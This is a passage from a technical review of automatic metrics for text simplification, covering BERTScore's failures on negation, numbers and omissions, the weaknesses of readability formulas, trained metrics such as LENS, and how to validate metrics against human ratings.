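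Consistent with this, Alva-Manchego and colleagues report a BERTScore precision of 0.984 for Rewrite A, with Reference 2 as the closest match. They suggest that such scores mostly reflect the parts of the sentence that a good simplifier would also have left unchanged. Readers can't tell from the raters' simplicity score of 0.551 that the result is missing either.

### Omitted facts

BERTScore's precision, like BLEU's, cannot detect omissions. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this in a dataset of shortened texts that people had rated for meaning and grammar. Recall correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.64 and precision at 0.36. For grammar, the correlations were 0.47 for precision and 0.29 for recall.

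Precision therefore doesn't account for missing facts, but evaluators of simplification may be tempted to report it alone because, of the three scores, it agrees best with simplicity ratings. Recall and F1 do fall when a fact is missing, but the size of the drop depends on how many tokens the fact takes up in the reference. The election result takes up five tokens in Reference 3 and one in Reference 2, though the reader loses the same fact either way.

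### Negation and opposites

Suppose the reference text for a drug leaflet says "Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant, and tell your doctor if you have kidney disease." A candidate that drops "Do not" reverses the first instruction. If the two missing tokens score 0.6 each and the other 18 match perfectly, precision is 1, recall is 0.96 and F1 is 0.98.

A careful writer might write "Avoid this drug during pregnancy, and let your doctor know about any kidney disease." Even if every changed word scores 0.85, F1 is only 0.92. The safe version scores lower because it changes more words, and each small difference lowers the average.

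The embeddings make this worse. *This is not correct!* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews earlier experiments on BERT and negation. In one, researchers hid the category word in simple statements and added "not" to half of them. BERT filled in the true category with or without "not", which made the negated statements false. In another, researchers damaged sentences step by step. Metrics that rely on models like BERT gave lower scores as other kinds of damage increased, but their scores for negated sentences stayed fairly high.

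BERTScore also has trouble with opposites. Words like "great" and "terrible" appear in much the same sentences, so a model that learns from context gives them similar embeddings. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested this by editing 100 restaurant reviews. Changing "Their pizza is the best" to "Their pizza is the worst" in one review gave a BERTScore of 0.86, while the harmless change from "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" gave 0.90. Across the reviews, the average scores for reversed opinions and harmless changes differed by no more than 3 points out of 100 on BLEU, METEOR or BERTScore.

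The contrast was greater with real tweets. A translation that turned "happiness" into "anger" scored 0.89, while one that Saadany and Orăsan counted as correct, with "My love is like clouds" for "Sweetie like clouds", scored 0.52. Over a set of 1,400 tweets, however, the mean BERTScore fell consistently as the number of sentiment errors rose. An evaluator comparing whole systems may therefore see the effect of such errors, but someone checking a single leaflet cannot rely on the score to show it.

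### Names, dates and numbers

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. In one of their examples, Hungary closed its border with Serbia on Monday night in the reference but on Tuesday in the translation. People ranked the pair 413th of 560 for similarity, but BERTScore ranked it 135th. Weekday names appear in almost identical contexts, so the model has little basis for distinguishing them.

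In another pair, the reference gives "lack of knowledge of the German language" as an obstacle to finding work, and the translation replaces German with English. People ranked it 558th, third from the bottom. BERTScore ranked it 131st and BLEU 313th, so the older metric came closer to people's judgement. BERTScore also makes the opposite mistake. It ranked a pair that gives a man's height as 5ft 11in and 1.80 metres near the bottom, at 551st, because it doesn't convert units.

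Wrong numbers are a particular worry in summaries of clinical trials, because a reader may act on a dose or a percentage. *FinNuE* (2025), a benchmark for financial text, makes several copies of a sentence with different numbers and checks whether the metric gives a higher score to the copy whose number is closer to the original. This test would also suit medical text, though it would be lenient for a leaflet, where any wrong dose is an error.

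### Scores in a narrow range

Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale. When Zhang and colleagues scored three German-to-English translation systems, the BERTScore recall values were 0.9425, 0.9417 and 0.9425. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of breaking text into separate claims, found that BERTScore varied by less than 0.05 across all conditions and concluded that the metric is of limited use for comparing them.

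Rescaling makes these differences look bigger. With a baseline of 0.83, a spread of 0.05 becomes about 0.29. But random variation grows by the same factor, so two systems that were hard to tell apart remain so. Rescaling can also mislead anyone comparing papers, since 0.66 in one may be the same result as 0.94 in another. A BERTScore is hard to interpret unless the paper states the model and whether it rescaled the scores.

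### Technical terms and their everyday synonyms

A better similarity metric would not have the blind spots described so far, but BERTScore would be a poor measure of simplicity even without them. Its purpose is to give nearly the same score to different wordings of the same meaning. An ideal version would therefore score "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" as equivalent, but a patient who has never seen the first term can make sense of a sentence only if it uses the second. In the *ReLay* survey described earlier, only about 6% of laypeople recognised "nephritis". Much of simplification consists of replacing such words, and the more accurately a metric measures meaning, the less its score will reflect the change.

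A well-edited reference could, in principle, correct for this. If it says "heart attack", a candidate that also says "heart attack" matches exactly and one that says "myocardial infarction" matches only approximately, so the plain candidate should score higher.

It should, if nothing else differs. Suppose the reference is "The patient had a heart attack" and that synonyms score 0.9. The sentence has seven tokens, counting the full stop.

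| Candidate | Changed words | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had a heart attack. | none | 1.000 |
| The patient had a myocardial infarction. | 2 | 0.971 |
| The person suffered a heart attack. | 2 | 0.971 |

The technical version and the third sentence lose the same number of points, although lay readers would hardly notice the change from "patient" to "person" and many would get stuck on "myocardial infarction". The score depends on how far each word is from the reference, not on whether readers know it. In a 20-token sentence, the two technical words would lower the score by only 0.01, less than most harmless rewording would.

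Averaging over a large test set helps somewhat, because a system that always keeps the jargon will lose those small amounts consistently, and they may show up in its average. But a system that rewords freely also loses points consistently, so BERTScore can easily favour a system that copies the source, jargon included, over one that rewrites every sentence in plain words of its own.

Weighting rare words strengthens the objection. The program calculates rarity from the references, so a technical term that none of them uses would get the highest weight, and the penalty for keeping it would grow. This seems worth trying for simplification. However, the method treats all words that are rare in the references the same way, so it would penalize an unexpected but easy word, or a place name the references omit, just as much.

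The objection also depends on the references being plain, and sometimes they aren't. Alva-Manchego and colleagues give the example "He was appointed Companion of Honour (CH) in 1988." A system removed only the abbreviation, exactly as one of the references did, so its BERTScore precision was a perfect 1.000. Raters gave the output 0.436 for simplicity, less than they gave Rewrite A. A reader who doesn't know what a Companion of Honour is wouldn't find out from either version. A rewrite that called it a British award would have been more helpful but scored lower on BERTScore.

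Good references are also expensive, and no set of them can cover every good rewrite. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition in which systems rewrote medical abstracts for the public. In 2023 the organisers collected four human-written versions of every sentence. BERTScore agreed with expert judges much better than the word-matching metrics did, but its rankings still differed from the judges'. The organisers concluded that there are many valid ways to rewrite a sentence, and that a small change in similarity to a reference could greatly change the message a patient takes away. For 2024 they stopped writing references for this task and paid people to judge every output instead.

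A more direct test is to change the intended reader and see whether the score changes. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite summaries of scientific papers for an undergraduate, a journalist or a domain expert. They expected a good metric to give lower scores to summaries rewritten for the wrong audience. BERTScore did so only weakly, with a rank correlation of −0.40 between the amount of change and the score. When the model made the summaries longer without adding information, the correlation was −1.00, although a score for content should not have changed. The audience result is based on ranking only four versions, so the exact figure means little, but the two results fit the idea that BERTScore responds more reliably to a text's length than to its intended reader.

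Cachola and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers, mostly researchers and professionals, which summaries best met their needs. BERTScore matched their choices no better than chance. This was a difficult test for BERTScore because the only reference available was a list of the titles of the papers being summarised.

### Newer embedding models

BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and developers have since released many stronger embedding models. Most of the newer ones produce a single embedding for a whole passage, so comparing two texts requires only one cosine similarity calculation. Tests from 2026 suggest that the weakness with facts remains.

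Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, built 83,263 sets of three texts: an original, a faithful rewrite in a different style, and a near-copy with one fact changed. For example, one near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium in a text about charged particles near a magnesium surface. Adeola tested a small recent model, F2LLM-v2-80M, on 8,327 of these sets. The model scored the false near-copy as closer to the original in 99.58% of them. The average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the false copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites.

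This was a severe test because the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, and the model's preference for the false copy grew with the length of the rewrite. Plain language rewrites are seldom that long. Still, a model that reliably recognised facts should not have failed almost every time.

Frias (2026) gives a reason for such results in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but they change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's test sentences, a reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%. When "Withhold the study drug" was changed to "Administer the study drug" in one instruction, the two versions still had a cosine similarity of 0.96. When Frias built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases overlapped equally with the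 original, the two strongest of nine model set-ups ranked the paraphrase above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The study is small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, but it indicates that good modern embeddings do contain information about reversals. However, simplification rarely produces such balanced pairs, because a good simplification changes many words and a dangerous error may change only one.

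Another approach is to train models to detect errors. Anschütz and colleagues did this for negation, using about 30,000 sentences with negated and paraphrased versions of each. They retrained BLEURT, a metric that uses BERT to predict people's ratings. On a standard set of planted errors, its measured sensitivity to negation rose from 0.15 to 0.93, but its sensitivity to replaced numbers rose only from 0.05 to 0.09. They also retrained a sentence-embedding model, which became much more sensitive to negation, but its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Retraining seems to help mainly with the kind of error in the training data.

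Larger metrics trained on ratings still miss wrong names. *REBEAL* (2026) planted errors in the references of a translation test and checked whether the metrics' scores changed. Two leading metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, missed a single wrong name in 38% and 30% of segments, respectively. Errors were easier to detect when there were more wrong names, but 87% of the real references with a naming error had exactly one.

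Adeola tried to fix this by training the model on the three-text sets. The model then put the faithful rewrite first in 29% of cases, up from 0.4% but still a minority. It also began to penalise omissions. On a standard set of news summaries, which are meant to leave things out, the correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. The same problem would arise with plain language summaries, which also leave out most of the original.

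The training also taught the model to ignore style. On a separate collection of texts rewritten in different styles, the average similarity between versions rose from 0.79 to 0.96. Adeola counts this as a success, and it is one for checking facts. But it leaves the score with even less information about whether the plain version is easier to read than the technical one.

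## Adding a simplicity score: readability formulas and trained metrics

BLEU, SARI and BERTScore compare a rewrite with a reference, but none of them directly measures how hard the rewrite's words and sentences are. Evaluators therefore often report a simplicity score alongside the similarity score. For decades they used readability formulas, which are based on features such as sentence length. Since 2022, researchers have also trained language models to predict how people would rate a rewrite.

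### What a readability formula adds

The most common formula is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, or FKGL:

FKGL = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a lower score means an easier text. The formula needs no reference, and it detects a difference that BERTScore nearly misses. "The patient had a myocardial infarction" and "The person suffered a heart attack" got the same BERTScore in the simplified calculation above, but their FKGL grades are 12.3 and 4.5.

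Syllables are only a stand-in for difficulty, though. "Nephritis" and "banana" have three syllables each, so FKGL treats them alike.

### Shorter sentences, worse text

Suppose a leaflet says: "Do not stop taking this medicine suddenly, because your blood pressure may rise quickly. If you feel dizzy when you stand up, sit down until the feeling passes, and then call your doctor."

A poor simplification system might produce: "Do not stop taking this medicine suddenly. Your blood pressure may rise quickly. You feel dizzy. You stand up. Sit down. The feeling passes. Call your doctor."

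| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 2 | 46 | 7.3 |
| Chopped | 27 | 7 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Original with five stray full stops | 33 | 7 | 46 | 2.7 |

The chopped version's score improves by almost five grades. But the text no longer gives the reason for the first instruction, and it seems to tell every patient to call the doctor. It has lost "because", "if", "when", "until" and "and then", which told the reader how the facts fit together. Removing these mostly short words slightly raises the average syllables per word, so the whole gain comes from the full stops. The last row shows that the score improves even when the full stops aren't in sensible places.

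Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, damaged the output of five simplification systems on Newsela news articles in six ways, such as inserting a full stop at random or replacing the longest word in a sentence with "the". They averaged the results over 100 runs. The output of one system, Dress-Ls, started at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.0. Inserting a random full stop in every sentence lowered the grade to 1.4, and also replacing each sentence's longest word lowered it to 0.2. Making both changes lowered BLEU from 23.7 to 17.1, but SARI fell only from 36.3 to 36.0.

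Much lighter damage was enough to change the ranking. Dress-Ls already had the best BLEU and SARI scores, but a system called Hybrid had a better FKGL. Adding a random full stop to 10% of the sentences in Dress-Ls's output put it first on all three metrics. Pairing FKGL with a similarity score therefore gives only partial protection against this kind of manipulation.

The formula's history helps explain the problem. Rudolf Flesch developed its forerunner in the 1940s from reading tests for schoolchildren. In 1975, researchers recalculated the weights for the US Navy, using 531 trainees and 18 passages from training manuals. People had written all of these passages, presumably with few mistakes. In such texts, long sentences tend to go with difficult material, but cutting a sentence in two doesn't necessarily make the material easier.

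Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting the formula's two components separately, along with the share of sentences a system splits. Hybrid's sentences average 12.4 words, down from 23.1 in the source, but it splits none of them, so its good grade came from deleting text.

Readability formulas remain standard in medicine, where the American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade reading level or lower for patient materials. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that used language models to simplify such materials. The models generally improved the readability scores, but only experts had judged whether the results were understandable, and no study had tested them on laypeople.

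### Eight formulas and five language models

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, checked whether readability formulas agree with readers of plain language summaries. They surveyed 18 research papers on producing these summaries and found that FKGL was the most popular readability measure. They then took 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers, some written by experts and some by GPT-3, which online workers had rated for reading ease from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with scores from eight formulas and five language models. In the table, a positive correlation always means agreement with people.

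| Score | What it uses | Pearson's r | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale-Chall | Unfamiliar words, sentence length | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Coleman-Liau | Letters per word, sentence length | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | Syllables per word, sentence length | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gunning Fog | Long words, sentence length | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| FKGL | Syllables per word, sentence length | 0.16 | 0.08 |
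| Spache | Unfamiliar words, sentence length | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Automated Readability Index | Characters per word, sentence length | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Linsear Write | Easy and hard words, sentence length | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 7B | Prompt | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | Prompt | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 0.34 |

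Flesch Reading Ease and FKGL both use average sentence length and average syllables per word, but their correlations differ (0.29 and 0.16) because they weight the two averages differently. Relative to sentence length, Reading Ease weights syllables nearly three times as heavily as FKGL does. This suggests that sentence length is the weaker of the two measures, at least for these summaries.

One of the summaries described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome and explained the term as "a very serious lung disease". Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, and all five models gave it 4 or 4.5. Its FKGL grade was 13.9, which is college level. FKGL doesn't measure whether a term is explained, and the long words in the disease's name raise the grade.

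The sample is small, with only 60 summaries of ten papers. At 60 summaries, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with true values from about 0.13 to 0.57. The models' results also depended on the prompt. The prompt used for the table told them to use their own judgement, because with a simpler prompt they sometimes tried to calculate FKGL. When the prompt instead listed guidelines for science communication, Gemma's correlation fell to 0.33, below the two best formulas.

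Cachola and colleagues also compared FKGL with Llama 3.3 70B on ten collections of scientific summaries. Both ranked a collection for children as the easiest. FKGL ranked arXiv computer science abstracts, which are written for specialists, as the second easiest, while the model ranked them last. Part of the reason is that technical texts are full of abbreviations, which can lower the FKGL grade. FKGL gave grade 10 to a medical abstract containing "GCDC" and "SPE", but grade 16.5 to a children's text about wind power with words like "harvesting" and "electricity".

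Cachola and colleagues recommend dropping FKGL for plain language summaries and using Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau together with language models.

### What readability measures capture

In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) argue that research on simplification has never clearly defined the quality it is supposed to measure. They calculated eight readability formulas and 1,066 other features of English texts, including word frequency, variety of vocabulary, grammar and links between sentences, and compared them with people's ratings of 600 simplified sentences and 500 simplified paragraphs.

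No feature correlated with rated simplicity above 0.22 for sentences or 0.30 for paragraphs, and none of the readability formulas was among the ten best features in either set. Even these low figures are probably inflated, because with 600 texts the best of a thousand unrelated features would reach about 0.14 by chance.

Rewrites that cut more words got lower ratings for meaning among the sentences, as one would expect, but higher ratings among the paragraphs. The two sets came from different systems and raters, so the difference may have several causes, but a measure that works on one set could easily mislead on the other.

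Cardon and Doğruöz also found mostly low correlations between the readability measures and automatic metrics such as SARI. They argue that measures, metrics and ratings that agree so little can't all be capturing the same idea of simplicity. They tested only two English datasets, the only suitable ones available to them.

### How LENS learns from ratings

A trained metric is fitted to human ratings of example rewrites, so the raters decide what counts as a good rewrite. *LENS* (Maddela, Dou and colleagues, 2022) was the first such metric for simplification.

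The researchers started with 100 Wikipedia sentences and 24 versions of each, from automatic systems, human editors and two crude baselines that copied the source or scrambled some of its words. University students rated the versions in an interface that marked every deletion, paraphrase and sentence split. The students corrected any wrong markings, then gave each version a single score from 0 to 100 for overall quality. Each version received five ratings, for about 12,000 in total. The researchers then rescaled each student's ratings by that student's average and spread.

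RoBERTa, the model often used for BERTScore, then turns the source, the candidate and one reference into lists of numbers c, s and r. LENS joins these into one long list:

H = [s; r; s⊙c; s⊙r; |s − c|; |s − r|]

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The products and differences show how far the candidate is from the source and from the reference. A small neural network turns H into a predicted rating z. With ten references, LENS makes ten predictions, keeps the highest, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is an average rating and 84 is one standard deviation above average.

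Training adjusts the network to reduce the gap between its predictions and the human rating h. Maddela and colleagues wanted the metric to accept different styles of editing, so the loss includes only the k highest predictions for each candidate:

L = (1/km) · Σⱼ Σ (hⱼ − z)²

The inner sum runs over those k predictions and the outer sum over the m training examples. Suppose people rated a candidate 0.5, and the predictions against four references are 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.9. If the last reference splits the sentence and the candidate doesn't, the low prediction is weak evidence of the candidate's quality. Using all four predictions gives a loss of 0.54. With k = 2, only 0.6 and 0.4 count and the loss is 0.01, so training doesn't push the network to match a reference of a different kind. References still matter, but on an older set of ratings LENS performed only slightly worse with one reference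 than with ten.

For a harder test, Maddela and colleagues took 60 long sentences added to Wikipedia in late 2022 and collected six rewrites of each, two by people and four by systems including GPT-3.5. They counted how often each metric put two rewrites in the same order as the raters, using only pairs on which all raters agreed. LENS had a τ of 0.33, meaning it matched the raters on about 67% of pairs. SARI had 0.15, or 57%, and BERTScore had 0.11, or 56%.

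FKGL's correlation was −0.36. The minus sign probably reflects that a lower grade means an easier text, in which case FKGL also agreed with people on about 68% of pairs. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because all the rewrites of a sentence covered the same content and most were fluent, so shorter words and sentences may well have been a sign of careful editing. An FKGL score doesn't show when that stops being true.

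LENS also measures more than simplicity. On the 600 sentences that Alva-Manchego and colleagues collected, its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings of simplicity but 0.81 with ratings of fluency. For meaning preservation the correlation was 0.67, about the same as BERTScore's 0.68. LENS was trained on students' ratings, so it reflects their preferences, and these may differ from those of a child or a patient.

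### Metrics without references

Good references are expensive, so several later metrics don't use them. *Towards Reference-free Text Simplification Evaluation with a BERT Siamese Network Architecture* (Zhao, Durmus and Yeung, 2023) introduces BETS, which scores simplicity and meaning separately. The simplicity score uses a BERT model trained on about 12,000 pairs of words and phrases that people had judged for difficulty. BETS pairs each new word in the rewrite with the most similar word in the source and averages how much simpler the new words are. It can therefore reward replacing "infarction" with "attack", which BERTScore can't do. For meaning, BETS matches each source word to the closest word in the rewrite, as BERTScore's recall does for each word in a reference.

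In word-choice exercises, training raised the share of cases where BERT picked the simplest of about six alternatives from 18% to 38%, but it still got most of them wrong. Three people rated rewrites of 70 sentences for simplicity and meaning, and BETS agreed with their ratings on both better than earlier metrics did.

Other reference-free metrics include LENS-SALSA, which is trained on ratings of individual edits; REFEREE, which is trained first on the scores of existing metrics and then on human ratings; and SLE, which predicts only simplicity.

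### Longer texts and German

LENS works on single sentences, and its agreement with people drops on texts of more than about 200 tokens. Maddela and Alva-Manchego (2025), in *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation*, tried to fix this without retraining. Their version, Agg-LENS, links each source sentence to similar sentences in the rewrite and the reference, scores each linked group separately and averages the scores.

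One of their tests used 120 pairs of simplified medical abstracts from Cochrane, for which three judges had chosen the more readable version. Agg-LENS had a τ of 0.43, agreeing with the judges on 86 pairs, and ordinary LENS had 0.38, agreeing on 83. REFEREE had 0.32 and a small Llama 3 model 0.12. Agg-LENS's advantage over older metrics is more convincing, since SARI and BLEU picked the less readable version more than half the time.

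On 500 simplified Wikipedia paragraphs, Agg-LENS had a correlation of 0.51 with rated simplicity and almost none with meaning preservation, so an evaluator who uses it still needs a separate check on meaning. SLE was designed to measure simplicity, but its correlation with rated simplicity was −0.07. LENS predicted comprehension test scores less well than it predicted rated simplicity, and Agg-BERTScore predicted the test scores slightly better than LENS did.

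Maddela and Alva-Manchego also planted errors in good simplifications and checked whether each metric lowered its score. When they removed information by deleting the longest 20% of sentences, LENS lowered its score in 60% of cases, Agg-LENS in 82% and REFEREE in only 11%. When the error was copying the source instead of simplifying it, REFEREE lowered its score in 92% of cases and Agg-LENS in only 47%. The small Llama 3 model was the only metric that was right at least 80% of the time on all six kinds of error.

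The metrics described so far are for English. *DETECT* adapts the LENS method to German and scores simplicity, meaning preservation and fluency separately. Because there were no large sets of German ratings, its developers trained it on scores from language models, using a rubric they refined with feedback from language models. It agreed with human raters better than BLEU, SARI and BERTScore, especially on meaning preservation. Training on model scores makes it much easier to build a metric for another language, but the metric can also repeat the models' mistakes. *DETECT* lists the instability of those models as a remaining problem.

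### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The metric's weaknesses therefore affect what the model learns to write. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024), a project to make scientific writing more accessible, began by rewarding only a good score on the Automated Readability Index. The model learned to shorten its output, sometimes to a single sentence, so the researchers added a safeguard against shortening it too much.

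 Without one, according to *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, this kind of training puts the meaning at risk.

In *Health Text Simplification*, Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024) trained models to simplify web pages about cancer, using a reward that combined simplicity and similarity. The reward rose as FKGL fell and as the output's embedding came closer to the source's. Llama 2 improved slightly on both FKGL and SARI, whereas Llama 3 8B improved its FKGL from 9.0 to 7.4 but its SARI fell from 25 to 20. Llama 3's output also shared less wording with simplifications written by nurses. Some of that drop may come from harmless rewording, which SARI also penalises.

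The nurses' rewrites made the text easier but lowered its average FKGL only from 8.1 to 7.7, so a model optimized for a much lower grade is no longer imitating them.

Rahman and colleagues also used the two scores to steer GPT-4. The program sent a simplification back for revision, up to three times, unless its BERTScore against the source was at least 0.95 and its FKGL was either at most 6 or three grades below the source's. The final texts averaged grade 4.8. Three nurse practitioners then compared 104 of them with the human versions, without knowing which was which. They found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 51% of cases and the human one in 38%. For preserving the meaning, they preferred the human version in 55% of cases and GPT-4's in 10%. The low grade went with text that looked easier to the reviewers, but the BERTScore check didn't protect the medical content well enough.

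*Right at My Level* (2026) describes a system that ties the reward to a particular reader. Its vocabulary reward is the share of the rewrite's content words at or below the reader's vocabulary level, minus the same share for the source. Separate rewards cover meaning and coherence. The vocabulary reward ignores common function words, which normally include "not", so the meaning reward has to catch a missing negation.

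Trained metrics are harder to exploit, but optimising for them also distorts the scores. Maddela and colleagues had a model write 100 versions of each sentence and picked the one with the highest average LENS score, using the other versions as references. For a small model, this raised people's average rating from 68.7 to 72.8, while picking by SARI, BLEU or BERTScore lowered it. The same method raised the LENS score of a larger model, T5-11B, to 74.4, just above GPT-4's 73.5. People still rated GPT-4 higher, at 93.6 against 90.1, and also preferred both versions of GPT-3.5, whose LENS scores were only 60.7 and 69.0.

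## Checking a metric against people's ratings

Evaluators can't tell from a metric's published record how well it will work on their own texts. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), developers have validated their metrics on different tasks, with different correlation measures and with human judgements of varying quality, and later comparisons have often found no correlation or inconsistent ones. Two checks are worth running before relying on a score: collecting people's ratings for a sample of rewrites to see how closely the metric's scores agree with them, and damaging good texts in known ways to see whether the score falls.

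### The rating question and the mix of systems

Alva-Manchego and colleagues, whose data supplied the Culver example, ran the ratings check on 600 rewrites, 100 from each of six systems dating from 2012 to 2020. They left out any rewrite that copied the source. Fifteen online workers rated how much easier each remaining rewrite was to understand than its source.

They then repeated the analysis on two older sets of ratings. One came from the study that introduced SARI, in which workers counted the successful paraphrases in 372 rewrites. The other came from Sulem and colleagues, who had native speakers judge whether each of 1,750 rewrites was simpler than its source, ignoring how difficult the words were. They used references that matched each question, with ASSET for general simplicity, TurkCorpus for paraphrasing and HSplit for structure. The table shows the size of each metric's correlation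 with the average rating.

| Metric | Easier to understand | Successful paraphrases | Simpler structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.617 | 0.241 | 0.090 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.500 | 0.241 | 0.430 |
| BLEU | 0.496 | 0.123 | 0.443 |
| SARI | 0.359 | 0.331 | 0.313 |
| FKGL | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.228 |

A different metric ranks first in each column, and BERTScore precision goes from first in one column to last in another. SARI does best when raters count changes, probably because it is the only one of these metrics that compares the rewrite with the source. Even then, its scores can disagree with the raters' counts. One rewrite made three successful replacements, such as "main" for "principal", and got an average count of 1.83 and a SARI of 0.462. Another changed only "represent" to "be" and got a lower count, 1.25, but a higher SARI, 0.587. Both rewrites kept most of the original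 words, which SARI rewards.

Raters may also answer a different question from the one on the form. One system shortened a sentence to "Jeddah is the principal gateway to Mecca" by deleting the clause about pilgrims. The result got the highest possible score for structure, even though the system hadn't split the sentence. A clean split of a sentence about a man's college years got 0.33 on a scale from −2 to +2.

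The table can also mislead because the published figures are absolute values, so a metric that ranks texts in reverse order looks as good as one that ranks them correctly. Davari, Ermakova and Krestel, in *Comparative Analysis of Evaluation Measures for Scientific Text Simplification*, kept the signs when they tested 16 measures on nine sets of simplicity ratings. One of those sets appears to be a slightly larger version of the structure ratings. On that set, BLEU's correlation was −0.10 and BERTScore recall's was −0.21, although the paper used ASSET references instead of HSplit's.

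BLEU's correlation of 0.443 with ratings of structure may therefore be negative. HSplit's references keep nearly all the source's words, so a rewrite that deletes half a sentence gets a low BLEU score, and raters seem to have liked some of those rewrites. Alva-Manchego and colleagues took the figure as a partial defence of BLEU and said the objections Sulem and colleagues raised in 2018 applied only to outputs that split sentences. If the correlation is negative, the figure does not support that defence.

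A metric's correlation with people's ratings also depends on which systems produced the rewrites. On the 600 rewrites, BERTScore precision had a correlation of 0.459 for the phrase-based translation system and 0.650 for the three neural systems. Across types of system, BLEU's correlation ranged from 0.295 to 0.546 and SARI's from 0.173 to 0.310. Most of these groups contain only 100 rewrites, so a measured correlation of 0.46 could reflect a true value from about 0.29 to 0.60. The choice of references made less difference. Pooling the references from all three collections raised BLEU's correlation only from 0.496 to 0.526 and lowered SARI's from 0.359 to 0.353.

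### Restricted range

Alva-Manchego and colleagues also split the 600 rewrites into a lower-rated and a higher-rated half. The correlation with people's ratings was weaker in the higher-rated half for BERTScore precision (0.287, compared with 0.512 in the lower-rated half), BLEU (0.235, compared with 0.405) and SARI (0.139, compared with 0.336).

Suppose people rate eight rewrites from 1 to 8, and the metric is off by exactly one point every time.

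| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Metric's score | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The correlation (r) between the metric's scores and people's ratings is 0.90 over all eight rewrites, but 0.45 within either the best four or the worst four. The metric's errors are the same size throughout, but the rewrites within each half differ less from one another, so the errors lower the correlation more. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

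The choice of systems in the sample can raise or lower a metric's correlation with people's ratings. For example, adding the output of a broken system can raise the correlation without improving the metric. Someone choosing between two good systems should therefore test the metric on good rewrites and look at a scatter plot as well as the coefficient.

Restricted range alone can't explain why scores matched people's ratings so much less closely in the upper half than in the lower half. The ratings extend further below the average than above it, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Alva-Manchego and colleagues suggest that unchanged words, which also gave Rewrite A its high BERTScore, are another cause. They conclude that a low score is a fairly good sign of a bad rewrite, but a high score doesn't reliably indicate a good one.

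They recommend using BERTScore first, to confirm that the output is of high quality, and then SARI to measure the gain in simplicity. Their results support the first step better than the second. In the better half of the outputs, where they recommend using SARI, its correlation with rated simplicity was only 0.139.

### How far the raters agree

Raters disagree with one another, and this limits how well any metric can agree with their average. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts. If a single rater has reliability R, the reliability of the average of k raters is

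Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

and the highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach is √Rₖ. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses this calculation for ratings of news summaries. The table applies it to the three sets above, treating the published agreement as the reliability of one rater.

| Rating question | Agreement | Ratings per text | Highest expected correlation | Best metric |
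|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful paraphrases | 0.176 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.331 |
| Simpler structure | 0.465 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.443 |
| Easier to understand | 0.386 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.617 |

The paraphrase counts are so noisy that even a perfect metric would reach only about 0.72, so small gaps between metrics on that set mean little. For the general simplicity ratings, individual workers agreed only moderately, but averaging 15 ratings per text removes most of the noise, so disagreement among raters does not adequately explain SARI's 0.359. With three raters per text instead of 15, the ceiling would have been 0.81.

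Raters agree even less on some widely used sets. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, calculated an agreement of 0.054 for simplicity ratings of Newsela rewrites and 0.228 for the set used in the harder test of LENS. They then had three specialists in language processing rate 80 new rewrites with a detailed rubric, and agreement rose to 0.671. The clearer instructions probably helped. The spread of quality may have helped too, because the rewrites came from four models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and agreement figures also tend to fall when the texts vary little in quality.

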